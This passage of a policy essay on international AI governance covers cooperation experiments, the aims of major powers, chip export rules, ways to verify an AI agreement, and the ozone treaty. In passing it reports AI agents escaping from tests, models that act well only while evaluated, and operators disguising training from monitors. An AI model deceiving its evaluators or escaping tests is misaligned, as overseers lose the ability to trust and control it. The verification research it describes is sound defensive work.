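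The collapse happened because, with an uncertain threshold, a player lost money by buying another chip even though the group gained. Between 100 and 200 chips, each additional €1 chip reduced the probability of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player. With the ordinary 5-cent benefit, the chip was worth 20 cents to each player and €2 to the group, so its buyer lost 80 cents. When the threshold was known to be 150, the chip that completed it saved its buyer the whole €15.

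When the threshold was uncertain, the students proposed slightly higher targets and pledged slightly more than when it was known, but their groups contributed only about half as much (77 to 80 chips on average, compared with 151 to 156). Most students broke their pledges when the threshold was uncertain, whereas 98 per cent kept them when it was known. Barrett and Dannenberg see this as an explanation of why countries agree on a climate goal and then act as if they were blind to the danger. AI declarations could work the same way. But governments that never took the danger seriously would also sign and then do little, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which explanation is right.

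Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated that cooperation should survive only if the range of possible thresholds was less than about 16 chips wide. They reported results for 500 students. With a range of 145 to 155, four of ten groups made certain of avoiding the catastrophe, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results, so the paper probably reuses those groups, which would mean the two experiments are not fully independent.

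Later experiments by other researchers found a weaker effect. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, objected that a single decision doesn't let players watch and respond to one another, as countries can. They had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds. When the threshold was known to be $120, 90 per cent of the groups reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, 30 per cent reached $120, the average value. A mid-game warning that narrowed the range to $108–132 raised this to 70 per cent, though with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement could have been due to chance. A vaguer warning made hardly any difference.

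In a follow-up, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five (*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*). When safety cost players half of their money on average, all 25 groups with a known threshold succeeded, and 80 per cent of those with an uncertain threshold reached its average value. When it cost three quarters, those figures fell to 64 and 28 per cent. Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold was higher than they had thought. They contributed more afterwards, but even with a precise warning only 36 per cent reached the new average. So uncertainty seems to hinder cooperation, but less drastically when players can watch each other, and knowing the threshold isn't enough to ensure success when safety is expensive.

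These experiments differ from decisions by governments in important ways. Students risked a few euros, whereas a state might be giving up military power. The online players, who were about 40 on average, address the objection that the subjects were students, but they still decided as individuals, with no parliament or army to persuade. The players also had equal resources and faced equal losses. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that it is extremely difficult to match the sums in such a game to the real costs of climate policy.

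The largest difference from AI is that every player knew there was a threshold and that crossing it would hurt, whereas governments don't agree even on that. If the results carry over at all, they suggest that not knowing where the danger begins matters more than disagreeing about how terrible an AI catastrophe would be. They also make governments' failure to set the thresholds they planned at Seoul look more serious. But a negotiated limit may not mark the point where the danger begins. A company might train a model slightly beyond it without causing a disaster, so states would have to impose the penalty themselves, as they did with trade restrictions in the ozone treaty.

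## What does each major power want, and what does it fear giving up?

Governments weigh AI's dangers against their own progress and their lead over rivals. Their official statements and recent decisions suggest that the United States most fears losing its lead in AI to China, while China most fears that the United States will hold it back. Many other governments worry more about being left without the technology. In a Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) call this a "fundamental misalignment" that better-designed summits cannot resolve.

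### The United States

The Trump administration wants the world to use American AI without letting rivals catch up. In November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, called the country "the global leader in advanced computing and super intelligence technology". The bureau promised to promote American technology abroad for legitimate business while keeping sensitive technology from anyone who might use it against American security. A government that believes it leads has little to gain from rules that bind every country equally. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the United States can regulate its AI companies at home, so it has no incentive to do so by international agreement.

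President Trump has treated falling behind as a greater danger than AI. On 14 September he said calls for his administration to slow AI down were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He was still arguing for unrestricted development to keep the American lead when Xi visited Washington ten days later, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

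His administration has still moved towards some safeguards. In late September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company. TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report, gives the deadlines they later accepted. By 31 December 2026 they are to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors, and announce a timetable for technical controls in critical areas, including cyber and biological security. By 31 January 2027 they are to set minimum standards for those controls. By then they will also try to convene independent board committees to judge whether they are complying.

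The accord could produce useful standards for auditing AI companies, which other governments might copy. But the companies will write the minimum standards and hire the auditors themselves, and coordinate the work through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. None of the commitments that TNOnline lists would have required OpenAI to warn Australia sooner about the Medicare breach.

The US administration would rather talk directly with China and work through groups of chosen partners than go through the UN. Wilkinson and colleagues describe one such group, "Pax Silica", as a coalition built on secure supply chains and economic advantage, with no claim to shared democratic values. Partners in such a group get access to American technology on terms the United States controls.

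### China

Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, but Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, has been more specific about the dangers. In a September essay that WYSO quotes, he warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security". He also feared that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software weaknesses on a large scale and attack critical infrastructure, and that foreign spy agencies were using AI to gather Chinese data.

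American officials also fear AI-assisted hacking, so the two governments could cooperate against it. Cooperating on political security would be harder, because Beijing would see a chatbot that helped Chinese users organise a protest as a threat, while Washington would see it as ordinary free speech. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had made a general promise in September to prevent misuse together, but that promise could fail once officials had to list examples of misuse.

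China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, alongside a new body of its own. The World AI Cooperation Organization will have its headquarters in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The 29 founders include ten African and twelve Asian states, plus Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026), an Arabic news report. The aims Xinhua lists include no limit on what members may build.

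Xi also presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt. Such models appeal to countries that don't want to need an American company's permission. They would also make some safety agreements harder to keep, because no government can recall a dangerous model once people around the world have copies.

China regulates AI strictly at home but is unwilling to accept outside limits on its development, according to the Bulgarian news report *Китай отговори* (Vesti.bg). Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its companies' training processes or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

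China's resistance to outside limits was clear in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in frontier AI. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers and more international cooperation, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. He said a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres.

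A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Their reaction is understandable, since Amodei wanted China to help slow the race while the United States stayed ahead. But we can't tell from it how China would respond to a proposal for equal limits without the chip restrictions.

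### Europe, Britain and countries without frontier AI

The European Union favours binding law, mainly to protect people's safety and rights, and has hoped that other countries would copy its rules. Wilkinson and colleagues find that this hasn't happened with AI. Many potential imitators have given up on strict regulation or turned to the United States or China. Critics say Europeans regulate too much for a region with few frontier AI companies and little chip manufacturing.

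European governments also fear losing growth and provoking the United States. Citing competitiveness, France and Germany lobbied successfully to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models before it became law. The EU still refuses to give up its right to regulate services sold to its citizens, as it showed when it defended the fine on X. But it has become more reluctant to use that right where it might drive investment away.

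Britain has put severe risks and joint testing at the centre of its diplomacy since the Bletchley summit. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, its current government promised to regulate AI but has focused on attracting American investment and bringing its business environment closer to America's. Testing fits that strategy better than a binding limit would, because it gives Britain influence without forcing companies to do much.

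India used its own summit to promote access and voluntary measures, and it also has a growing American partnership to protect. The Straits Times reports in *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* that leaders of the Quad (India, Australia, Japan and the United States) met in Manila on 17 November, while Trump was seeking closer AI cooperation with the other three countries. A cap at today's level of AI would leave India behind both leading powers, so it has reason to be wary of one.

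Most lower-income countries have no frontier AI and depend on the United States or China for the technology. Wilkinson and colleagues say many of them put access to computing power, training data and infrastructure ahead of rules of their own. For a health ministry without enough doctors, a chatbot that gives decent medical advice next year may matter more than an engineered pathogen that may never appear. The ministry can also bargain for the chatbot but can do very little to prevent the pathogen. These governments are therefore likely to resist limits on AI that don't come with a promise of access.

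### One chip rule, two explanations

A state that cares about relative gains may reject a deal that benefits both sides. Suppose the United States has 75 units of computing power and China has 15, roughly in proportion to the shares reported by the UN panel. Chinese companies rent enough American chips in Malaysia to add 5 units to China's total, and the profits let American companies add 2 units at home. Both countries now have more computing power, but the American lead has shrunk from 60 units to 57, and the United States has less than four times as much as China, down from five times. An American official who cares only about what the country gains would allow the rental, but one who cares mainly about the lead would forbid it.

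Chinese companies had been renting chips in this way for several years. American rules stopped them from buying the most advanced chips but seemed to let them use the same chips in data centres elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as a result.

BIS acted against this on 16 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also covers companies from other countries under American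 arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. It can apply to chips that a foreign data centre already owns, if the centre starts selling their computing power to any of these companies.

Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences for advanced chips, because American officials think chips sent there are more likely to be diverted. Brazil and Indonesia are founding members of China's new AI organisation. The US Bureau of Industry and Security did not cite their membership as a reason for the rule, but both countries can see from it how much their access to AI depends on decisions in Washington.

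The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China's foreign ministry had already called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the United States was applying its law to other countries' business. The ministry said the rule went against what the two countries had agreed, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China could restrict exports of minerals that American manufacturers need, but an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* thought new controls on rare earths would wreck the countries' trade truce.

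The two countries were also arguing about copied models. In September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, including Anthropic's Claude. The method, distillation, trains one model on another's answers. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies used distillation.

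The table compares how each side explains the measures in dispute.

| Measure | American explanation | Chinese explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on renting chips abroad | They stop embargoed countries from using American computing power against American security | They are coercion meant to suppress Chinese high-tech industry |
| Action against distillation | It stops Chinese companies from extracting American capabilities | It attacks a common technique in pursuit of a monopoly |
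| Amodei's slowdown with chip controls | It gives safety work time to catch up without handing China the lead | It is a plan to contain China |

The American explanations have some support in theory. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader cuts safety when its closest rival is just behind, so a larger lead can allow more caution. A distilled model might also acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. But a larger lead makes the world safer only if American companies use the extra time for safety work, and the chip rule doesn't require them to.

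China also has good reason to see the rule as containment. The rule applies to customers based on where their parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese laboratory with excellent safeguards would face the same restrictions as a reckless one. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, told WYSO that Beijing would ask what cooperation on frontier safety could look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the AI talks with China and also pushed the chip rule through, so he presumably thinks the two policies are compatible. But his Chinese counterparts may suspect that any limit he proposes has the same purpose as the rule.

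### Companies and domestic politics

Governments also have to deal with companies that have far more money and technical knowledge than their regulators. In December 2025 Goldman Sachs estimated that the largest data centre companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, and the companies' plans have since exceeded that. The European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. They also cite a report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Regulators often have to rely on what developers tell them, because they cannot test the most advanced models independently or force companies to disclose everything.

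Companies don't all want the same thing from government. Nvidia profits from selling more chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the industry's most prominent opponent of controls on chip exports to China until he resigned in early November. Anthropic wants stricter controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and won support from two of his main competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. All three men run companies that would risk losing customers and investors by slowing down alone, so they face much the same problem as governments in a race.

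In a Just Security essay written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Chesterman called it "the tragedy of AI governance" that those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa. He noted that many AI developers apparently believed their own work could threaten humanity's existence, even as companies were cutting or sidelining their safety teams. He suspected that the largest companies called for regulation partly because rules friendly to them would raise their competitors' costs.

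The 2026 calls to slow AI development only partly fit Chesterman's description. The heads of leading laboratories have considerable power, and they now say they want to slow down. Amodei's proposals would hold back Chinese competitors more than American ones, which fits Chesterman's suspicion, but the outside evaluators he proposes would also constrain his own company, Anthropic. The American government could make every American laboratory slow down at once, but it has chosen a voluntary accord instead.

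Domestic politics gives Washington stronger reasons to be tough on China than to restrain American companies. Maria Cantwell, a senior Democratic senator, accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep advanced chips from China. An analyst told The Straits Times that other Democrats are signalling they will demand stricter controls when the new Congress meets in January. A president who agreed to a joint limit would probably be accused of helping China catch up. China's leaders also have economic reasons to resist limits, because they are counting on AI to raise industrial productivity.

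### The case for waiting

Governments may be right to avoid joint restraint for now. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, and negotiators writing a treaty today would have to guess how one might happen. Chesterman favours an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but he admits that governments created the IAEA when the effects of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs were still fresh. He also accepts that fears about AI may be overblown. The break-ins of 2026 showed that AI agents can escape from tests, but the damage Australia reported was small. If negotiators planned for escaped agents, they might leave the world exposed to something worse that nobody had foreseen.

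Early rules can also lock in mistakes. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licensing rules for AI chips. BIS never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The United States could withdraw its rule alone, but the parties to a treaty would have to renegotiate it together. Technical limits also go out of date. The new chip rule's threshold equals about 750 H100 chips today, but a data centre would reach it with about 375 chips twice as powerful.

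Delaying AI could do serious harm if AI speeds up medical research or makes expert advice cheap, and people in poor countries might lose the most. A rival could also sign an agreement and secretly break it. If AI gives the winner a lasting advantage, a state that kept its promise might never recover. Smaller countries have a further reason to wait before regulating, which Chesterman considers rational, because strict rules could drive companies elsewhere.

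However, governments usually demand less certainty when the danger comes from a rival. The United States restricted access to rented chips around the world without waiting for China to cause a disaster with them, even though it risked lost sales and retaliation. A government willing to accept those risks can't reject joint safeguards merely because the dangers are unproven. It needs to argue that the safeguards wouldn't work or would cost too much.

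The risk that early rules will lock in mistakes is mainly a reason to make them flexible. David Collingridge, who first described the dilemma over early rules, thought keeping decisions reversible was more promising than trying to predict every harm. An AI agreement could expire after three years unless its parties renewed it, or it could allow a technical committee to update its thresholds. Flexibility has limits, though, because changing a rule later could not undo the spread of a pathogen.

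The cost of delay depends on how powerful AI turns out to be. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by only about 0.5 per cent over ten years. If he is right, delaying the whole gain by a year would cost at most roughly half a per cent of one year's output. If AI is much more powerful, delay would cost far more, but an accident could also be much worse. A limit on new frontier models would still let people use existing ones.

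The best reason for a government to refuse a limit on AI that nobody can check is that other governments might cheat. That reason hardly applies to sharing warnings about accidents, because a government that warns others and never gets a warning in return can keep developing AI as fast as before.

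## Could states check that others were keeping an AI agreement?

Governments could probably check that others were keeping to a limit on large-scale AI training if each let foreign inspectors and instruments into its data centres. They could check very little about how armed forces use AI. For anything in between, what they could check depends on what the agreement limits and how much each state is willing to show its rivals.

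### What an agreement would have to make visible

Chips are the easiest thing to count. A data centre with more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, uses so much land and electricity that a government can hardly hide it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, estimates that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 chips. It says that detection is uncertain at 1,000 chips and likely to be quite difficult below 100.

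Inspectors would have to enter a building and read the serial numbers to count the chips inside. Factory records would help, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI. But no method accounts for every chip already sold. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022 and is still pursuing smugglers. In the best-known case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, who pleaded not guilty, according to The Business Times' *The tough AI questions looming over the Trump-Xi summit*.

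Large training runs are harder to identify. From outside, a government can tell that a data centre is busy, but it can't yet reliably tell whether the chips are training a new model or running a finished one for customers (inference). Instruments inside the building could help distinguish the two, but they would not show what the model was learning.

Other governments can see when a company releases a model and can read what it publishes about its tests. To confirm that the tests took place, they need records or their own people in the laboratory. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers a model to the public. Chinese rules do not give independent evaluators a continuing role during development, and Dario Amodei has only proposed embedding evaluators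 in American laboratories. Even evaluators with full access could be misled, because a model might behave well only while someone is testing it. Official Chinese guidance now lists models that deceive their evaluators as a risk.

Military use of AI is the least visible. A satellite photograph of a drone doesn't show whether a person or a program chooses its targets. An inspector who read the program could not rule out that the military could install a different version the next day.

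### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

A government that intends to keep its promises may still have good reason to keep inspectors out, because they may see things that would help a rival win a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why such limits are rare, since a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect.

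In their model, one state could arm secretly and another monitors it. Leaving aside a small discount for future benefits, the first state has no reason to cheat if:

(chance that cheating comes to light) × (value of keeping the deal) ≥ (chance that arming succeeds) × (gain from success) − (cost of trying)

Other states discover cheating if monitors detect it or the new weapon appears. Suppose the deal is worth 20, an attempt to arm costs 1, and success would bring 60. To deter an attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success, monitors need about a 17 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles, they need about a 44 per cent chance. A technology that a state can develop quickly therefore requires closer monitoring.

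Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. They also describe a security requirement, which is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking or arming itself than by keeping the deal. If a state can safely allow only enough access for a 30 per cent chance of detection, and its rival needs 44 per cent, they can't make a deal that would benefit both. In the model, some deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed nothing else of military value.

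Iraq is their most striking example. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

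The same problem would arise if Chinese inspectors visited an American data centre that held the weights of an unreleased model and also ran software for the Pentagon. They could count the chips without learning much else, though the layout of the power and cooling systems would be useful to a saboteur. Checking a training run would mean reading code and data, which could teach them how to build the model. If they copied the weights, they would have the model itself. Inspectors can't copy a missile this way, so the risk from inspections may be greater for AI than for many older weapons.

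The Pentagon could move its work to another building, but China would then want to know what was happening there. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma. States may want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones, and almost every technology has both.

Some information about AI is less sensitive. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that leading companies in both countries probably already understand the industry's general technical measures, so publishing them would be unlikely to change the balance. That is a good argument for sharing overall figures, but it doesn't do much to justify access to model weights or military servers.

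### One complete design

The draft agreement of November 2025 shows what thorough verification might involve. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China could keep a halt in place for decades.

The proposed agreement's main limit is on the amount of computation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would not need approval. Developers could also retrain existing models, using up to 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would stop companies from repeating work they had already done by 2025.

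A developer seeking approval would have to give the coalition's technical body supervised access to all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing.

Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to bring it into a declared facility. The register would list the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead, and monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The cut-off of 16 chips comes from the training limits. At half their top speed, in a low-precision format, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach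 10²⁴.

Inspectors would then use cameras, power meters and measurements of network traffic to check what the registered chips were doing. They could also rerun some of the work an operator had declared and see whether the results matched. If they couldn't rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Any member could request a challenge inspection to look for hidden sites, and the country concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the council would decide by consensus, so either of its first members, the United States and China, could block an inspection of itself.

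A government that suspected a breach would notify the other state, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then order closer monitoring, demand that the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, and the others would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. The council would review the attack afterwards. This avoids the veto but is dangerous, because bombing an American or Chinese data centre would still mean attacking a nuclear power.

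The drafters accept that governments are not yet willing to sign an agreement like this, and they propose starting with confidence-building measures. Their design also requires the most access to the training code of leading laboratories, where Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is likely to be worst. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data away, but they would still remember what they had read.

### What researchers have demonstrated

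The best practical evidence so far comes from a test on a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it. The probe would belong to the inspector, because the operator controls the software that reports a chip's own readings and could falsify them.

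The researchers also tried to disguise training as inference. A detector they had prepared for such tricks caught most of the attempts, and the disguises made training considerably slower. But they tested only a few tricks on one chip. A government would also have to let inspectors in to fit the probes, and probably let them stay on site.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses similar measurements to check whether a chip is doing what its operator has declared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for signs of training in a whole site's power use. This would be much less intrusive, but the paper relies on simulated data because it lacks measurements from real data centres.

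Other methods are still proposals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would put taps on every cable carrying data in or out of a data centre. The taps would record short codes calculated from the data. Inspectors could later demand the original data and use the codes to confirm that nobody had altered it. Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other controlled. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

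Cryptographic proofs could let a developer show that it had run a particular computation without revealing the model's weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) examines what such proofs require and finds that some of the hardware is missing. For example, nobody has published a design for a network card that records a commitment to a model's data as the data pass through it.

### The hard cases

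A limit on computation gets weaker as algorithms improve. The draft agreement cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 unregistered H100s could then do it in a week. The coalition could keep lowering its thresholds, but eventually it would have to monitor home computers.

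The drafters therefore want to ban research that makes training much more efficient. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. Whistleblowers could report secret projects. But a few people with ordinary computers might make a breakthrough, and the draft offers no reliable way to detect them.

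By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many of those are free to download. The draft, written in August 2025, would allow people to keep using existing models, on the grounds that there was little sign that running them could substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption looks weaker after the break-ins of 2026, and The Business Times reports that AI systems have begun to improve themselves with minimal human intervention. If running a model is dangerous, inspectors need to know what people are asking it to do, which is far more intrusive than confirming that nobody is training a new one.

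Developers could also spread training across many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that this would make hidden clusters harder for inspectors to find, although whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose them. If training ever worked well across thousands of consumer devices, checks on specialised AI chips would miss it.

Promises about human control are even harder to check. Suppose China and the United States put in writing the Shenzhen understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions. An officer's approval would look the same in a computer log whether she had studied the evidence for an hour or clicked a button after two seconds, and neither country is likely to show its rival the log. A commander could also comply fully for years and then switch to automatic mode when a war began. Such a promise might still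 influence training and procurement, but a rival could not safely rely on it.

### How soon could verification work?

Estimates vary a good deal from task to task.

| Task | Optimistic view | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|
| Register clusters of chips | 120 days, the draft agreement's deadline | Sites with fewer than 100 chips may stay hidden |
| Monitor entrances and perimeters | Less than two years | Governments may refuse to admit foreign monitors |
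| Distinguish training from other work | 97 per cent accuracy on one chip | Tests on whole sites have used simulated data |
| Monitor chips remotely | Months, with less secure tools | Two to five years for secure tools, plus time to install them |

The estimate for perimeters comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which says existing fences and cameras are probably good enough if both sides can monitor them. The estimates for remote monitoring date from 2024, and the draft agreement reports no known significant progress by late 2025.

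Optimists and sceptics also disagree about what governments would do with good evidence. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* claims that these tools could let both countries slow AI development without naively trusting each other. Amodo supplies equipment for this research, so it has an interest in promoting the tools. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's breaches because it wants to protect the agreement, and if that is right, better detectors would achieve little.

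*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has Chinese and Western co-authors, takes a position between these two. It argues that verification could expand what the US and China can do together, but that the methods "vary in maturity" and need more testing. This seems the fairest reading of the evidence. Governments could start checking large, declared data centres fairly soon, but they should not expect to catch a small secret project or verify how a rival's army makes decisions.

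### How much of the gap does this explain?

The difficulty of verifying compliance is a good explanation for the lack of binding limits on training and military AI, but it doesn't explain why governments have done so little to develop and test verification tools together. They could do that before agreeing on any limit.

It explains even less about the lower levels of cooperation. Two governments don't need inspectors to agree on what counts as an AI incident or to staff a telephone line. Yet in mid-November the channel that American and Chinese officials had discussed in September was still not operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cited Reuters. Senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly.

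Suspicion can affect these modest steps too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that, because the two countries are rivals, worries about access and verification could disrupt any talks between them on AI safety. A government might wonder, for instance, whether its rival was reporting only trivial incidents. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) recommends a modest approach called "AI safety in parallel", in which each country does safety work at home. This avoids some of these worries because it requires no foreign inspectors.

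States could also begin with limits on things they can already see, as the naval powers did with large warships. With satellites and electricity records, they could largely verify a cap on the size of new data centres. But the United States has by far the most computing power, so it would have the most to give up, however well the cap could be verified.

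## Why did states act faster on the ozone layer than on the climate?

In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals damaging the ozone layer, 13 years after two chemists first suggested the danger. They signed a climate convention in 1992, yet greenhouse gas emissions are still near record levels. In both cases, gases released in one country harm people everywhere, and no country can solve the problem alone. But action on ozone had three advantages, only some of which apply to AI: the chemicals cost little to replace, few companies made them, and those companies could sell substitutes.

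### From a theory to a treaty

Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators because earlier coolants could poison people or catch fire. They later used even more CFCs to propel the spray from aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift slowly upwards and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists had already linked ozone loss to skin cancer.

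The United States, which used nearly half of the world's CFCs, acted early, as Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). An executive at DuPont, the largest producer, told senators that the theory that CFCs deplete ozone was "purely speculative". But American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most sprays, at little cost. European governments refused to go that far. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its large producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), strongly influenced British policy.

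From 1983 the United States asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing extra. The talks had stalled by 1984. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to do research and share information but not to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. This "ozone hole" alarmed the public and changed the negotiations.

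In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of an international freeze on CFCs, though it still denied that they were an imminent hazard. Sunstein says its reasons remain unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, and American companies had made progress on substitutes, which they probably expected to sell more successfully than their foreign rivals could. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans had developed the substitutes in secret.

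At Montreal in September 1987, the United States wanted a 95 per cent cut in CFCs and the Europeans wanted a freeze. They settled on a 50 per cent cut by 1998 and a freeze on halons, a related group of chemicals, from 1992.

Governments were acting mainly on a forecast when they adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The negotiators had a detailed assessment from 1986, which predicted large ozone losses if CFC use kept growing. Scientists were still investigating the cause of the Antarctic hole, and the NASA panel that attributed the hole mainly to CFCs didn't report until 1988. Sunstein counts that panel among the influences on the protocol, but it can only have influenced what came afterwards.

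### Why the United States wanted others to join

The Reagan administration was divided over the treaty until its economic advisers compared the costs and benefits. They found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached a similar conclusion. The table gives the EPA's estimates for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars, with the ozone loss expected in each case.

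| Policy | Benefits | Costs | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 10.4% | 49% |
| Countries adopt the protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

By these figures, acting alone would bring the United States benefits worth about 65 times the cost. The estimates are rough because they rely on predicted deaths up to 2165 and give a lot of weight to benefits in the distant future. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, acting alone would still have been worthwhile.

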